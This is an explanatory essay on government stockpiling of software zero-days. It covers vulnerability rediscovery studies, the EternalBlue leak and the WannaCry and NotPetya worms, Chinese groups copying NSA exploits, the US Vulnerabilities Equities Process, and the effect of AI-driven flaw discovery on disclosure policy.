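Most of that difference probably comes from the kind of flaw. Bug trackers include any serious flaw that anybody reports, even if it is easy to find and hard to exploit. BUSBY's staff picked flaws for which they could write a working exploit, and they were skilled enough to look where others did not. Tools also matter, because many researchers run fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes, and people who use similar fuzzers on the same browser tend to find the same bugs. Herr and colleagues count it as rediscovery when Google's own fuzzers and an outsider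 find the same flaw. They argue that attackers run fuzzers too, which is reasonable but less relevant to flaws that somebody found by reading code. The four products in the table are also largely open source and attract many bug hunters, whereas about 60% of BUSBY's exploits were for closed software, mostly Microsoft's.

Other features of the method push the estimate down. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could observe each flaw only between the first report and the patch. At OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the web, that period can be as short as a week. A stockpiled flaw can stay unpatched for years, and other people can find it throughout that time. The count also misses some rediscoveries. OpenSSL's best-known flaw, Heartbleed, was in the code for more than two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within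 days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so even this famous rediscovery isn't counted.

The first version of the paper, from July 2017, reported higher rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues combined these with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the American government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Chrome's records had labelled many bugs as duplicates because Google's automated testing, or the same person, had reported them twice. The October revision corrected the rates and dropped the NSA calculation, because nobody outside government knows how an agency's flaws differ from those in a bug tracker.

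Anyone can check Herr and colleagues' data, which is how its errors were found, but nobody can check RAND's because BUSBY's exploits remain secret. RAND's sample is still more relevant to an agency's stockpile, and I don't expect a bug tracker to replace it. Herr and colleagues do mention some evidence from a real stockpile. Somebody else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in a leaked set of NSA tools, though five flaws are too few to estimate a rate of rediscovery.

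The disagreement matters because the American government considers the likelihood of rediscovery when deciding which flaws to disclose. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. But Herr, based on his first, higher figures, told CyberScoop that the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly. All these measurements predate AI systems that search code for flaws in bulk. Such systems could make rediscovery more common if many people run similar ones on the same code.

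### Anderson's lone attacker

An attacker needs only one flaw, which the defender has to find first. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* presents a small model of this problem, and the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the same name quotes its parameters. In the model, Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each with a mean time between failures of a billion hours, so a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers, but he has a day job and can spend only 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian works for the British Army and has to find Paddy's bug before Paddy does.

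Suppose Brian's side puts in 10 million hours a year, ten thousand times as many as Paddy. A tester who works h hours finds a given bug with probability

1 − e^(−h/1,000,000,000).

Paddy has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given bug in a year, so with a million bugs he can expect to find one. Brian's chance is about 1%, so he finds nearly 10,000 bugs a year, and the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is also 1%. At this pace Brian would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding it.

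The result depends on there being a great many bugs, all equally hard to find. If there were ten bugs instead of a million, and each took 10,000 hours to find on average, Paddy would still find about one a year, but Brian would almost certainly find all ten because he tests for a thousand times that long. The result also depends on the two testers searching independently. If they use the same tools and start in the same places, Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug is much higher than 1%.

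The bug trackers can be used to roughly test whether all bugs are equally hard to find. If they were, and if people reported them independently, about 6% of the Chrome flaws with a second report should also have a third. Herr and colleagues found about 20%. For Android, the expected share is about 12%, and they found roughly 30%. One flaw in their data had 11 duplicate reports. This suggests that some flaws are much easier to find than others, although uneven patching times and researchers following each other's work would produce the same pattern.

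Anderson's argument still holds for the hard flaws. Brian's hours of testing remove the easy ones, but an attacker as patient as Paddy and more skilled can search among those that remain. That would also explain why BUSBY's flaws lasted for years in products that thousands of people were testing.

### Does fixing a flaw shrink the supply?

People in the field call the flaws in a product sparse if finding and fixing them noticeably reduces the number left, and dense if there are so many that fixing them makes no difference. Ablon and Bogart report that in 2014 the security analyst Dan Geer argued that flaws are sparse enough for the American government to corner the market in them, but Schneier, who later worked on the bug-tracker study, believed they are plentiful.

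If Geer is right, every flaw an agency reports to the software's maker leaves the agency's adversaries with one fewer to use, and a government could exhaust the supply by buying flaws and having them fixed. Keeping a flaw secret would then deprive the public of a lasting gain in security.

If flaws are plentiful, an attacker who loses one finds another, and disclosing a flaw protects people only from attackers who already had it. Ablon and Bogart note that some would take this as a reason to keep a stockpile. But if flaws are plentiful, the agency also loses little by disclosing one, because it can find a replacement about as easily as the attacker can. The argument for keeping a flaw is strongest when it was hard for the agency to find and would be just as hard for anyone else.

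Two searchers may rarely find the same flaw because there are a great many flaws, or because there are only a few and each is extremely hard to find. A low rediscovery rate does not show which explanation is right, and Ablon and Bogart point out that both could be true at once.

Following one body of code over time gives better evidence. Ozment (2005) did this for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and found that people reported fewer flaws in its old code as the years passed. His larger study with Stuart Schechter in 2006 confirmed the decline, but found that it started later and was slower than he had first thought. They found at most one reported flaw per 30,000 lines of code. Reports may have fallen because the flaws were running out or because people lost interest in old code, and counting reports cannot show which.

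Other evidence suggests that flaws are dense, at least in large systems. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, cites an argument that testing such systems soon brings diminishing returns, once the most obvious bugs are gone. He doubts that finding and patching flaws is worth the effort in the long run. Ablon and Bogart write that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, which would be hard to explain if flaws were scarce everywhere.

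Whether flaws are sparse or dense probably differs from product to product, and it can change. Ablon and Bogart describe how a rewrite can remove flaws from a program or make previously unexploitable ones exploitable, so their density can fall or rise. The decline Ozment found was in code that OpenBSD's developers had left mostly unchanged. The phones and browsers that agencies most want to break into get new code every few weeks, which brings new flaws.

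## EternalBlue, the NSA exploit that leaked

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The NSA reportedly used it in secret for more than five years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Within three months, other attackers had built it into WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that caused billions of dollars in damage.

Most public information about the NSA's side comes from the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 Washington Post article that quotes anonymous former NSA employees. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) notes that no part of the American government has officially acknowledged developing or using EternalBlue, though Microsoft and several journalists have concluded that it came from the NSA.

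### An exploit that needed nothing from the victim

Windows computers share files and printers by exchanging messages in a protocol called SMB. The software that answers these messages runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. EternalBlue sent messages that this software mishandled, which let the attacker run code on the computer. The computer only had to be switched on, unpatched and reachable over the network, and nobody had to open a file or click on anything. Stuxnet's shortcut exploit, by comparison, worked only when someone opened a folder.

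Lechtik and Grossman explain in *UPSynergy* (2019) how a related NSA exploit called EternalRomance worked. The attacker sends an SMB message of one type in the middle of an exchange of another type. Windows applies the wrong routine to the message, which moves the address where Windows will store the next data it receives. Later messages land outside the memory reserved for them, much like the overlong caption in the photo viewer. If the attacker has arranged the memory well beforehand, these messages overwrite something that gives him control.

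Anyone with a foothold in a network could use EternalBlue to take over other vulnerable machines there. One former NSA employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to fishing with dynamite. In its early years it often crashed the target computer, earning it the nickname EternalBlueScreen, and NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. The NSA kept it secret for five years, which is about the median time that RAND later estimated BUSBY's flaws stayed secret.

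### From the first release to the worms

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish exploits for firewalls and offer more tools at auction |
| 8 January 2017 | They publish a list of files that includes the Eternal exploits |
| 14 February 2017 | Microsoft cancels its monthly patches |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaws behind EternalBlue and three related exploits |
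| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the Windows exploits |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread |

How the Shadow Brokers got the tools is still unclear. Fortune (2016) reported in September that investigators doubted both popular explanations, a leaker like Edward Snowden and a Russian break-in at NSA headquarters. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had allegedly taken almost the entire library of hacking tools, but that does not establish how the group got its copy.

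Microsoft did not say who had told it about the SMB flaws. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that the company thanked many people for reporting other flaws that month but nobody for these. According to the Daily Herald article, the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) reports that on the day the Shadow Brokers released the files in April, Microsoft told journalists that nobody except reporters had contacted it about the material. Both accounts can be true, because the NSA could have reported the flaws without mentioning the group or its files.

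The article gives no date for the warning. A former official said that the Obama administration decided after the August release to alert any affected makers, and by January the Shadow Brokers' list made it obvious that the group had the Eternal exploits. Microsoft then called off its February patches at the last minute with little explanation, according to Threatpost. This is speculation, but Microsoft may have needed the extra month to fix SMB.

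Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), published on the day of the April release, covers twelve of the exploits. Microsoft had patched the flaws behind four of them a month earlier and had fixed those behind another five before that, including the print-spooler flaw used by Stuxnet. The last three worked only on product versions it no longer supported.

*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) identifies another exploit in the same release that the list omitted. This exploit, EpMo, gives higher privileges to an intruder who is already on a computer. It worked on versions of Windows up to Server 2008 R2, which Microsoft still supported. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 9 May without announcing it, so anyone could download an exploit with no patch for the 25 days between the release and the fix.

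### The damage

WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment in Bitcoin to decrypt them. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that made the program spread by itself. By 15 May it had infected 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser (Riechmann, 2017, *Cyberattack has not affected U.S. government, White House says*). WannaCry disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil.

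Estimates of the cost are rough. That December, Bossert blamed North Korea for the attack and wrote that it had "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017). Itkin and Cohen put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, and neither figure comes with a calculation.

NotPetya, which governments later attributed to Russia, exploited the same Windows flaw. It could also spread with passwords it stole from infected computers, so it reached some patched machines. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each worm in the billions.

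### Copying an exploit by watching it work

In 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* showed that a spying group had used some of these tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. For the previous two years, the Shadow Brokers had seemed to be the reason other people had them. Earlier research had linked the spying group, which Symantec calls Buckeye and other companies call APT3, to China's Ministry of State Security.

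On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. In both attacks it installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that keeps a hacked computer open to further commands. Buckeye installed it using its own exploit tool, which used the same SMB flaw as EternalRomance but didn't contain EternalBlue.

Symantec could not determine how Buckeye got the NSA's tools. It thought the group might have rebuilt them from recorded network traffic, and considered a badly secured NSA server or a rogue insider less likely. Symantec's press statement, in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, was more definite, describing this as the first case the company had seen of a group recovering unknown exploits used against it and using them to attack others.

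Lechtik and Grossman, of the security company Check Point, found good evidence for the recording theory. SMB messages carry numbers that identify a connection, and these normally change from one connection to the next. Buckeye's developers had written fixed numbers into their tool, all from a narrow range, as though they had copied them from a recording. They had also left in unused pieces of message headers and text that looks like the names of a computer and its user.

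Buckeye also did work it could have skipped if it had the NSA's full collection. EternalRomance needs a second flaw that reveals memory addresses, and the one it used stopped working with Windows 8. The NSA had solved this in a later exploit, EternalSynergy, by reusing a flaw from a third exploit. Buckeye instead found a new zero-day, which Microsoft did not patch until March 2019. Lechtik and Grossman think the recording most likely came from a Chinese machine that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was monitoring the network.

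The second known case is older. Itkin and Cohen, also at Check Point, found that by October 2014 APT31, another group linked to China, had copied an NSA exploit called EpMe, which dates from 2013 or earlier. The exploit gave an intruder with ordinary access full control of a Windows computer. APT31's copy contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw EpMe exploited. In the NSA's collection, that code belonged to a module that EpMe shared with EpMo, an exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's developers apparently kept the code because they did not fully understand what they were copying.

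Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the NSA's actual files rather than a recording of traffic. The group could have captured them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or it could have broken into the servers from which the NSA ran its operations. The American arms maker Lockheed Martin eventually caught APT31's copy and reported it. Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited on 14 March 2017, the same day it patched the one used by EternalBlue.

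Only the last of those routes involves breaking into anything that belongs to the NSA. To use an exploit, an agency has to send it to someone else's computer, and anyone recording what happens there may get enough to rebuild it. Each use therefore risks losing the exploit, however well the agency guards its own copy. The risk is highest against the targets an intelligence agency cares about most, because other states' spies and security services are the most likely to be watching.

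The rediscovery estimates by RAND and by Herr, Schneier and Morris leave out such copying, because whoever copies an exploit does not report it. Under RAND's method, the EternalRomance flaw would have counted as secret until March 2017, although a second state had by then been exploiting it for almost a year.

### Stockpiling or slow patching

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that stockpile vulnerabilities. His *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft of the exploit to the American military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen, and called for a rule requiring governments to report flaws to software makers. Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* spread the blame more widely, assigning some to users who had not patched and a little to Microsoft for writing the faulty code. But Schneier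 stressed that the NSA had chosen to keep the flaw secret years before the others became involved.

The NSA's defenders answered that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. Lawfare's *Microsoft's Response to WannaCrypt* compared people who had not installed the patch to someone who falls ill after eating with unwashed hands. Bossert said the NSA was "not at all" at fault, according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*. In a May briefing published by The American Presidency Project, he had argued that the exploit was only one part of a larger tool that criminals or a foreign state had put together.

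The defenders are right that Microsoft released its patch 31 days before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and 59 days before WannaCry. But the patch was ready in time because the NSA had discovered the theft and warned Microsoft, and because the Shadow Brokers held back the Windows exploits for eight months after their first release. If they had published everything in August 2016, attackers could have built WannaCry before a patch existed.

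The first release contained fifteen exploits for firewalls. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, counts two or three of the flaws as zero-days, in products from Cisco and Fortinet among others. The Fortinet case is less certain, because a rewrite may already have removed the flaw from newer versions. Cisco learned of its flaw when everyone else did, so the defence that customers could already have installed a patch does not apply to it.

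According to press reports that Healey cites, the NSA had known for three years that someone had compromised these tools. It did not tell Cisco, and it did not feel obliged to warn the makers because it had monitored networks for signs that foreign spies or criminals were using the tools and saw none. Healey thought this might count as a success, since the NSA could keep using the flaws and apparently nobody else had found them. The Buckeye case makes such monitoring look less reliable. Buckeye had been attacking targets with a copy of DoublePulsar since March 2016, almost a year before Microsoft patched the flaw those attacks used. Either the NSA did not notice the attacks, or it did and a fix still took many months.

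Slow patching did much of the harm in May 2017, because a computer with the March update was safe from EternalBlue. Ledgett (2017), a former deputy director of the NSA, gave a weaker version of this argument in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*. He described WannaCry as an attack on Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Microsoft patched XP only after the outbreak, and according to FedScoop, Ledgett suggested that the company deserved some blame for not doing so in March. But emptywheel cites several reports that most of the trouble was on Windows 7. That correction helps Ledgett's side, since Windows 7 users had had two months to install the patch.

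Slow patching was also predictable. Ledgett himself explained that large companies often run custom software that an update can break. An agency that knows many organisations take months to update also knows that a warning after a theft will come too late for some of them. The government also did not make the March patch sound urgent. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained that nobody senior had publicly said how serious it was. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an official alert issued after the April release, did warn that unsupported software was at particular risk.

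According to The Conversation, if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had far longer to update and many would have replaced their computers, so a worm built on EternalBlue in 2017 would have had many fewer victims. Ledgett objects that attackers study patches to learn what they fix, then attack everyone who has not yet installed them. Disclosure in 2012 might therefore have brought some of the attacks forward. But those attackers would have had to write their own exploit, whereas WannaCry's makers could download one that the NSA had spent years making reliable.

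The NSA would have lost intelligence by disclosing the flaw, and outsiders cannot judge how much. Ledgett called disclosing every flaw "unilateral disarmament". The leaked collection suggests this is an exaggeration, because it still included exploits for flaws that Microsoft had patched between 2008 and 2010. These exploits, known as n-days, remain useful against targets who put off updates.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* accepted Smith's comparison with stolen missiles but argued, contrary to Smith, that the government should guard its weapons better instead of giving them up. It found no evidence that the NSA was hoarding hundreds of unused flaws, and argued that the agency was exploiting a small number of very useful ones. The leaks are consistent with that, but the size of the stockpile mattered little in 2017, when flaws in one Windows service were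 enough for both worms. Better security might have stopped the Shadow Brokers, but it would not have stopped Buckeye if Buckeye copied its exploit from traffic that the NSA had sent to a target.

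## The United States process for keeping or disclosing flaws

In about 2012, the NSA chose to keep the flaw behind EternalBlue. The American government already had a written procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which a 2010 policy had set up. ("Equities" are the interests an agency has at stake.) Under this process, the agencies that want to use a flaw and those that want it fixed decide together, but in practice most of them ignored it. A former White House staffer told Healey that the process was "dormant" in those years, and that the NSA reviewed its own flaws without formally consulting other agencies.

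President Obama revived the process in January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, and moved the final decision from the NSA to the White House. The public learned of this that April, when officials described the process to support their denial of a Bloomberg report that the NSA had been exploiting Heartbleed for two years. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the Trump administration published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Its default is to disclose a flaw unless the government has an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

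### From submission to decision

Suppose an NSA team finds a flaw in a firewall that both American hospitals and foreign ministries use. The flaw qualifies for review if the firewall's maker doesn't know about it, nobody has published it, and the government discovered it after 16 February 2010, when the first policy took effect. The team submits a description of the flaw, a list of affected products, and a recommendation to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. It must do this "as soon as is practicable", but there is no fixed deadline.

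The submission goes to a secretariat, which the NSA runs but which must stay neutral. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the flaw then has five business days to accept or oppose the recommendation. If the Department of Homeland Security objects to keeping the firewall flaw, specialists from both sides have seven business days to agree. If they fail, they send options to the Equities Review Board.

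The board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Its members all come from within the government: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, and the Justice delegation includes the FBI. Healey counts Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security as the defensive side, though Homeland Security also has law-enforcement agencies that may want to use flaws.

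The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that claimed an interest and loses the vote has five business days to appeal to the National Security Council. While an appeal against disclosure is pending, the flaw stays secret. If nobody appeals, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. A disputed disclosure can take about nine weeks from submission, counting 25 business days of deadlines and up to a month's wait for the board.

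The agency that disclosed the flaw must follow up with the maker, and if the maker is too slow, the government can take other steps to reduce the risk. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year until someone discloses the flaw or makes it harmless. An agency that sees someone else exploiting the flaw must report this immediately, and discussions must restart by the next business day. This rule might have helped in the Buckeye case, but only if the NSA had noticed the attacks.

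The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or advise some users on how to protect themselves without explaining why.

### The questions the board asks

An annex to the charter lists what the board should consider. Many of the factors concern defence, such as how widely people use the product, what an attacker would gain, and how likely adversaries are to find the flaw. Others concern what intelligence the flaw has produced, whether the agency could get it another way, and whether disclosure would reveal a source. The board also considers the damage to relations with companies and foreign governments if outsiders learned that the United States had known about the flaw.

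Some questions are about whether disclosure would help. Attackers can learn about a flaw by studying its patch, so the board should ask whether enough people would install the patch to outweigh that risk. In the firewall example, the hospitals' reliance on the product favours disclosure, but less strongly if half of them would take more than a year to install the patch.

The charter assigns no weights to these questions, so two boards could give the same answers and still reach different decisions. The questions are also hard to answer. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, points out in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that even Microsoft struggles to judge how much risk a flaw poses. It may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other companies have built that code into medical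 devices or cash machines. She doubts the government can do better.

### Flaws that skip the review

The charter exempts flaws from review if they are covered by agreements with partners or tied to sensitive operations, with the details in a classified annex. An agency must report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has, but the board does not decide what happens to them. Flaws that researchers already plan to disclose quickly also skip the review, which does no harm.

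The best-known case of a flaw going unreviewed came before this charter. In 2016 the FBI reportedly paid a six-figure sum for a tool that could open an iPhone 5C used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. According to Healey, the FBI bought only the use of the tool, and a non-disclosure agreement barred it from learning which flaw the tool exploited. Officials decided that a review would be pointless because they knew too little about the flaw. FBI director James Comey said the bureau had bought the tool on these terms to save money. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, thought the case should have gone to the board anyway.

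Healey warned that any agency could avoid disclosure by buying exploits in this way. The exemption also covers some of the flaws that most need review. Zero Day explains that sellers ask for a non-disclosure agreement when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. A flaw bought under such an agreement is therefore more likely than most to be in someone else's hands already, yet the agreement keeps it from the board. Flaws that a foreign agency lends to the United States under a written understanding are also exempt, even though a second government certainly has them.

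### What the public figures leave out

In the autumn of 2015 the NSA stated that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The other 9% were flaws that vendors fixed before the NSA notified them or that the NSA kept secret for national security reasons. The figure covered only products made or used in the United States. A senior NSA official later said it also left out trivial flaws and those in outdated software.

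Outsiders can learn little from a percentage without a total. If the NSA reviewed 100 flaws and disclosed 91%, it kept at most nine, but if it reviewed 5,000, it could have kept 450. Even with a total, outsiders would know only one year's additions to the stockpile, which may also contain flaws from many earlier years and flaws exempt from review.

The first count of disclosed flaws came in a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Senator Ron Wyden published in early 2025. It showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. The board had reviewed ten of these in earlier years and decided each time to keep them. The document did not give the number of flaws reviewed, kept or exempted in 2023, or how long the government had held those ten.

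The 39 disclosures are not a reliable basis for estimating how many flaws the government kept that year. If they were 90% of the year's decisions, it would have kept only about four. But ten of the 39 were older flaws from the stockpile, and nobody outside the government knows how many others the board reconsidered and kept. The ten do confirm that the yearly review sometimes reverses a decision. They don't show whether the board released them because they had become less useful or because somebody else had started exploiting them. If somebody else was exploiting them, the number would be rare evidence of how often others find or copy flaws held by the United States.

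Congress requires a public report each year on how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those the makers then patched. The 2023 report omitted the second number because, according to the intelligence office, nobody collects it. This gap is strange because the process is meant to get flaws fixed, and its charter tells agencies to follow up with makers.

### Healey's estimate of the stockpile

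In 2016, Healey and a class of graduate students at Columbia University made the most detailed public estimate of how many flaws the NSA might have bought and kept. They calculated it in two ways, starting with a budget line from the Snowden documents that gave the NSA $25.1 million to buy flaws covertly in 2013.

| | Simple version | More detailed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws bought | 250 at $100,000 each | 52 at $250,000 to $1 million each |
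| Of these, in American or allied commercial products | 250 | 44 |
| Kept, if the NSA disclosed 91% | about 25 | about 5 |
| Kept by the whole government | about 75 | about 15 |
| Upper limit, allowing for a threefold error | about 225 | about 45 |

They estimated the whole government's total by multiplying the NSA's purchases by three, assuming that the NSA found about as many flaws itself as it bought and that other agencies together bought about the same number again. They concluded with moderate confidence that the government had kept dozens of flaws a year before 2014. For later years, they concluded with high confidence that it had kept fewer than ten a year, mainly because of a press report that the White House had reviewed about 100 flaws in one year and kept about two.

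The weakest step is applying the 91% disclosure rate to flaws the NSA had paid for. An agency that pays up to $1 million for a flaw presumably wants to use it, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent the agency from telling the maker. If the NSA had kept all 44 commercial flaws in the more detailed version, its purchases alone would have added 44 a year instead of about five.

From these yearly numbers, Healey estimated a total stockpile in the dozens and found it hard to reach a figure much above 50 or 60. He assumed that use exposes half of the flaws each year, that others find a quarter, and that an unused flaw has a half-life of 12 months. That half-life looks much too short given RAND's study, published the following year, in which half of the flaws stayed secret for five years.

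The effect on the total is large. If a stockpile gains flaws at a steady rate and each flaw always runs the same risk of being lost, its size levels off at

yearly additions × average life.

A half-life of one year means an average life of about 1.44 years. With 36 additions a year, a number chosen only to illustrate "dozens", the stockpile would level off at about 52. With RAND's average life of 6.9 years, it would level off at about 248. At five additions a year, which fits Healey's estimate for the period after 2014, RAND's average gives about 35. A stockpile of dozens is therefore plausible for flaws kept under the revived process, if the board keeps only about five a year, but the stockpile built up before 2014 may have been several times larger than Healey thought. His estimate also leaves out weapons systems, products rarely used in America or allied countries, and n-days.

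### The argument over keeping flaws

Supporters of keeping flaws first point to the intelligence that flaws provide. People now encrypt many of the messages that agencies used to read in transit. As Fortune summarised the argument in 2016, spies and police can now only hack the target's own device, and they need flaws to do it. Joyce's point that patience is usually enough answers this argument well for company networks but not for phones.

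A second argument for keeping flaws is that disclosing the ones America holds would not disarm anyone else. Healey cites Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who saw no clear evidence that Russia and China use the same flaws as American intelligence. The low rediscovery rate RAND found supports them. Inglis replied that the NSA's staff are "not the smartest guys on the planet", and that fewer flaws are better even if there is little overlap. A more direct objection is that using a flaw can create overlap, as it did when the two Chinese groups copied NSA exploits.

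A third argument is that Russia and China will not disclose their flaws in return, which would make American disclosure what Ledgett called "unilateral disarmament." They probably won't, but an American hospital that installs a patch is safer either way. The United States does lose access to foreign computers that install the same patch, so the decision should depend on who uses the product. The Shadow Brokers' first release included exploits for Cisco products and for TopSec, a Chinese firewall that hardly anyone in America uses. The Cisco exploits caused an outcry, but few people complained that the NSA had kept the TopSec flaws.

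The main argument for disclosure is that governments run the same software as everyone else. In October 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, told organisations to immediately patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. AI had helped find the flaws. The following month the NSA's own classified network went offline. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed systems that had failed to restart after patching, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, while the NSA called it a temporary problem during routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the outage supports disclosure, because the NSA needed the fix as much as any business with a website did. It also supports the other side, because the fix was disruptive and some organisations will put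 off installing a patch for that reason.

Leaks such as EternalBlue's are another reason to disclose, and guarding the tools better is only a partial answer.

Makers also have less reason to cooperate with a government that hides flaws in their products. Healey called the loss of trust after the Shadow Brokers' release "monumental". The NSA has since tried to regain some of that trust. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw instead of exploiting it, and won praise for a change of culture, though OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* was sceptical. Makers cannot tell from one well-publicised disclosure how many other flaws the agency is keeping.

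Disclosure is the better choice for products that much of the country relies on and that makers can update quickly. The case for secrecy is much stronger for equipment used mainly by the target. The charter's questions allow the board to make this distinction, but the public has to trust that it does. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argued that publishing official information about the process, with clear oversight, would increase public confidence. The 2017 charter met part of that request. Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, wants Congress to make disclosure the default by law. The law currently covers only the reporting, so a president can change the rest of the process. Healey told Zero Day he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

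### The Chinese and British rules

China's rules give the state early access to flaws that others have found. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The same regulation forbids sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Reporting to the ministry is voluntary for researchers, but failing to report can bring penalties. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found the Log4j flaw, one of the most serious in years, and told the American foundation that maintained the software. The ministry then suspended its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud business for six months for failing to inform it promptly, according to Chinese press reports.

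Whether Chinese spies exploit these reports is harder to establish. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares them with bodies that include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks from China. Both findings are circumstantial, since neither traces an attack to a particular report. Google's counts since 2023 show no steady rise in zero-days used by Chinese espionage groups. Still, a spy service that sees a serious flaw before a patch exists could exploit it, and the regulation does nothing to prevent this.

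Britain's process is closer to the American one. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, published an outline of it in November 2018. The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first and passes any it wants to keep to a board, whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre. The government reviews each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year. Flaws that a foreign partner has already reviewed are exempt from the process. The centre defends British networks but is part of GCHQ, so the final decision is made closer to the intelligence agencies than it is in Washington. However, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the British process from outside, and the American one has no equivalent. IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under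 Trump... for now* describes both GCHQ and the NSA as routinely keeping some zero-days for attack.

### A flood of flaws found by AI

The American process was designed to handle about a hundred flaws a year. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that AI will find so many flaws that the government needs to change how it decides which to keep. Michael Daniel chaired the review board under Obama and long defended the process in public, so his support for moving beyond it carries some weight.

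Disclosure figures support their premise. Google reported that month that disclosures of new flaws had doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. If agencies found even 5,000 qualifying flaws a year with the help of AI, a board that meets monthly would have more than 400 on each agenda. The specialists could settle most of them beforehand, but agencies would still have to submit every flaw, and each interested agency would have to respond within five days.

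AI also weakens the argument that a secret flaw is likely to stay secret. In May 2026 Google reported the first case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, and the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* predicts that doing so will take far less money, time and skill. Others would then find the same flaws more often and replacements would be cheaper, so an agency would gain less by keeping any one flaw.

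The best argument against disclosing more flaws is that makers and users cannot fix them as fast as AI finds them. Disclosing one more flaw to a maker that already has a thousand unfixed may protect nobody for months. A review board could disclose the most dangerous flaws first, but it would still have to decide what to do with the rest in the meantime.

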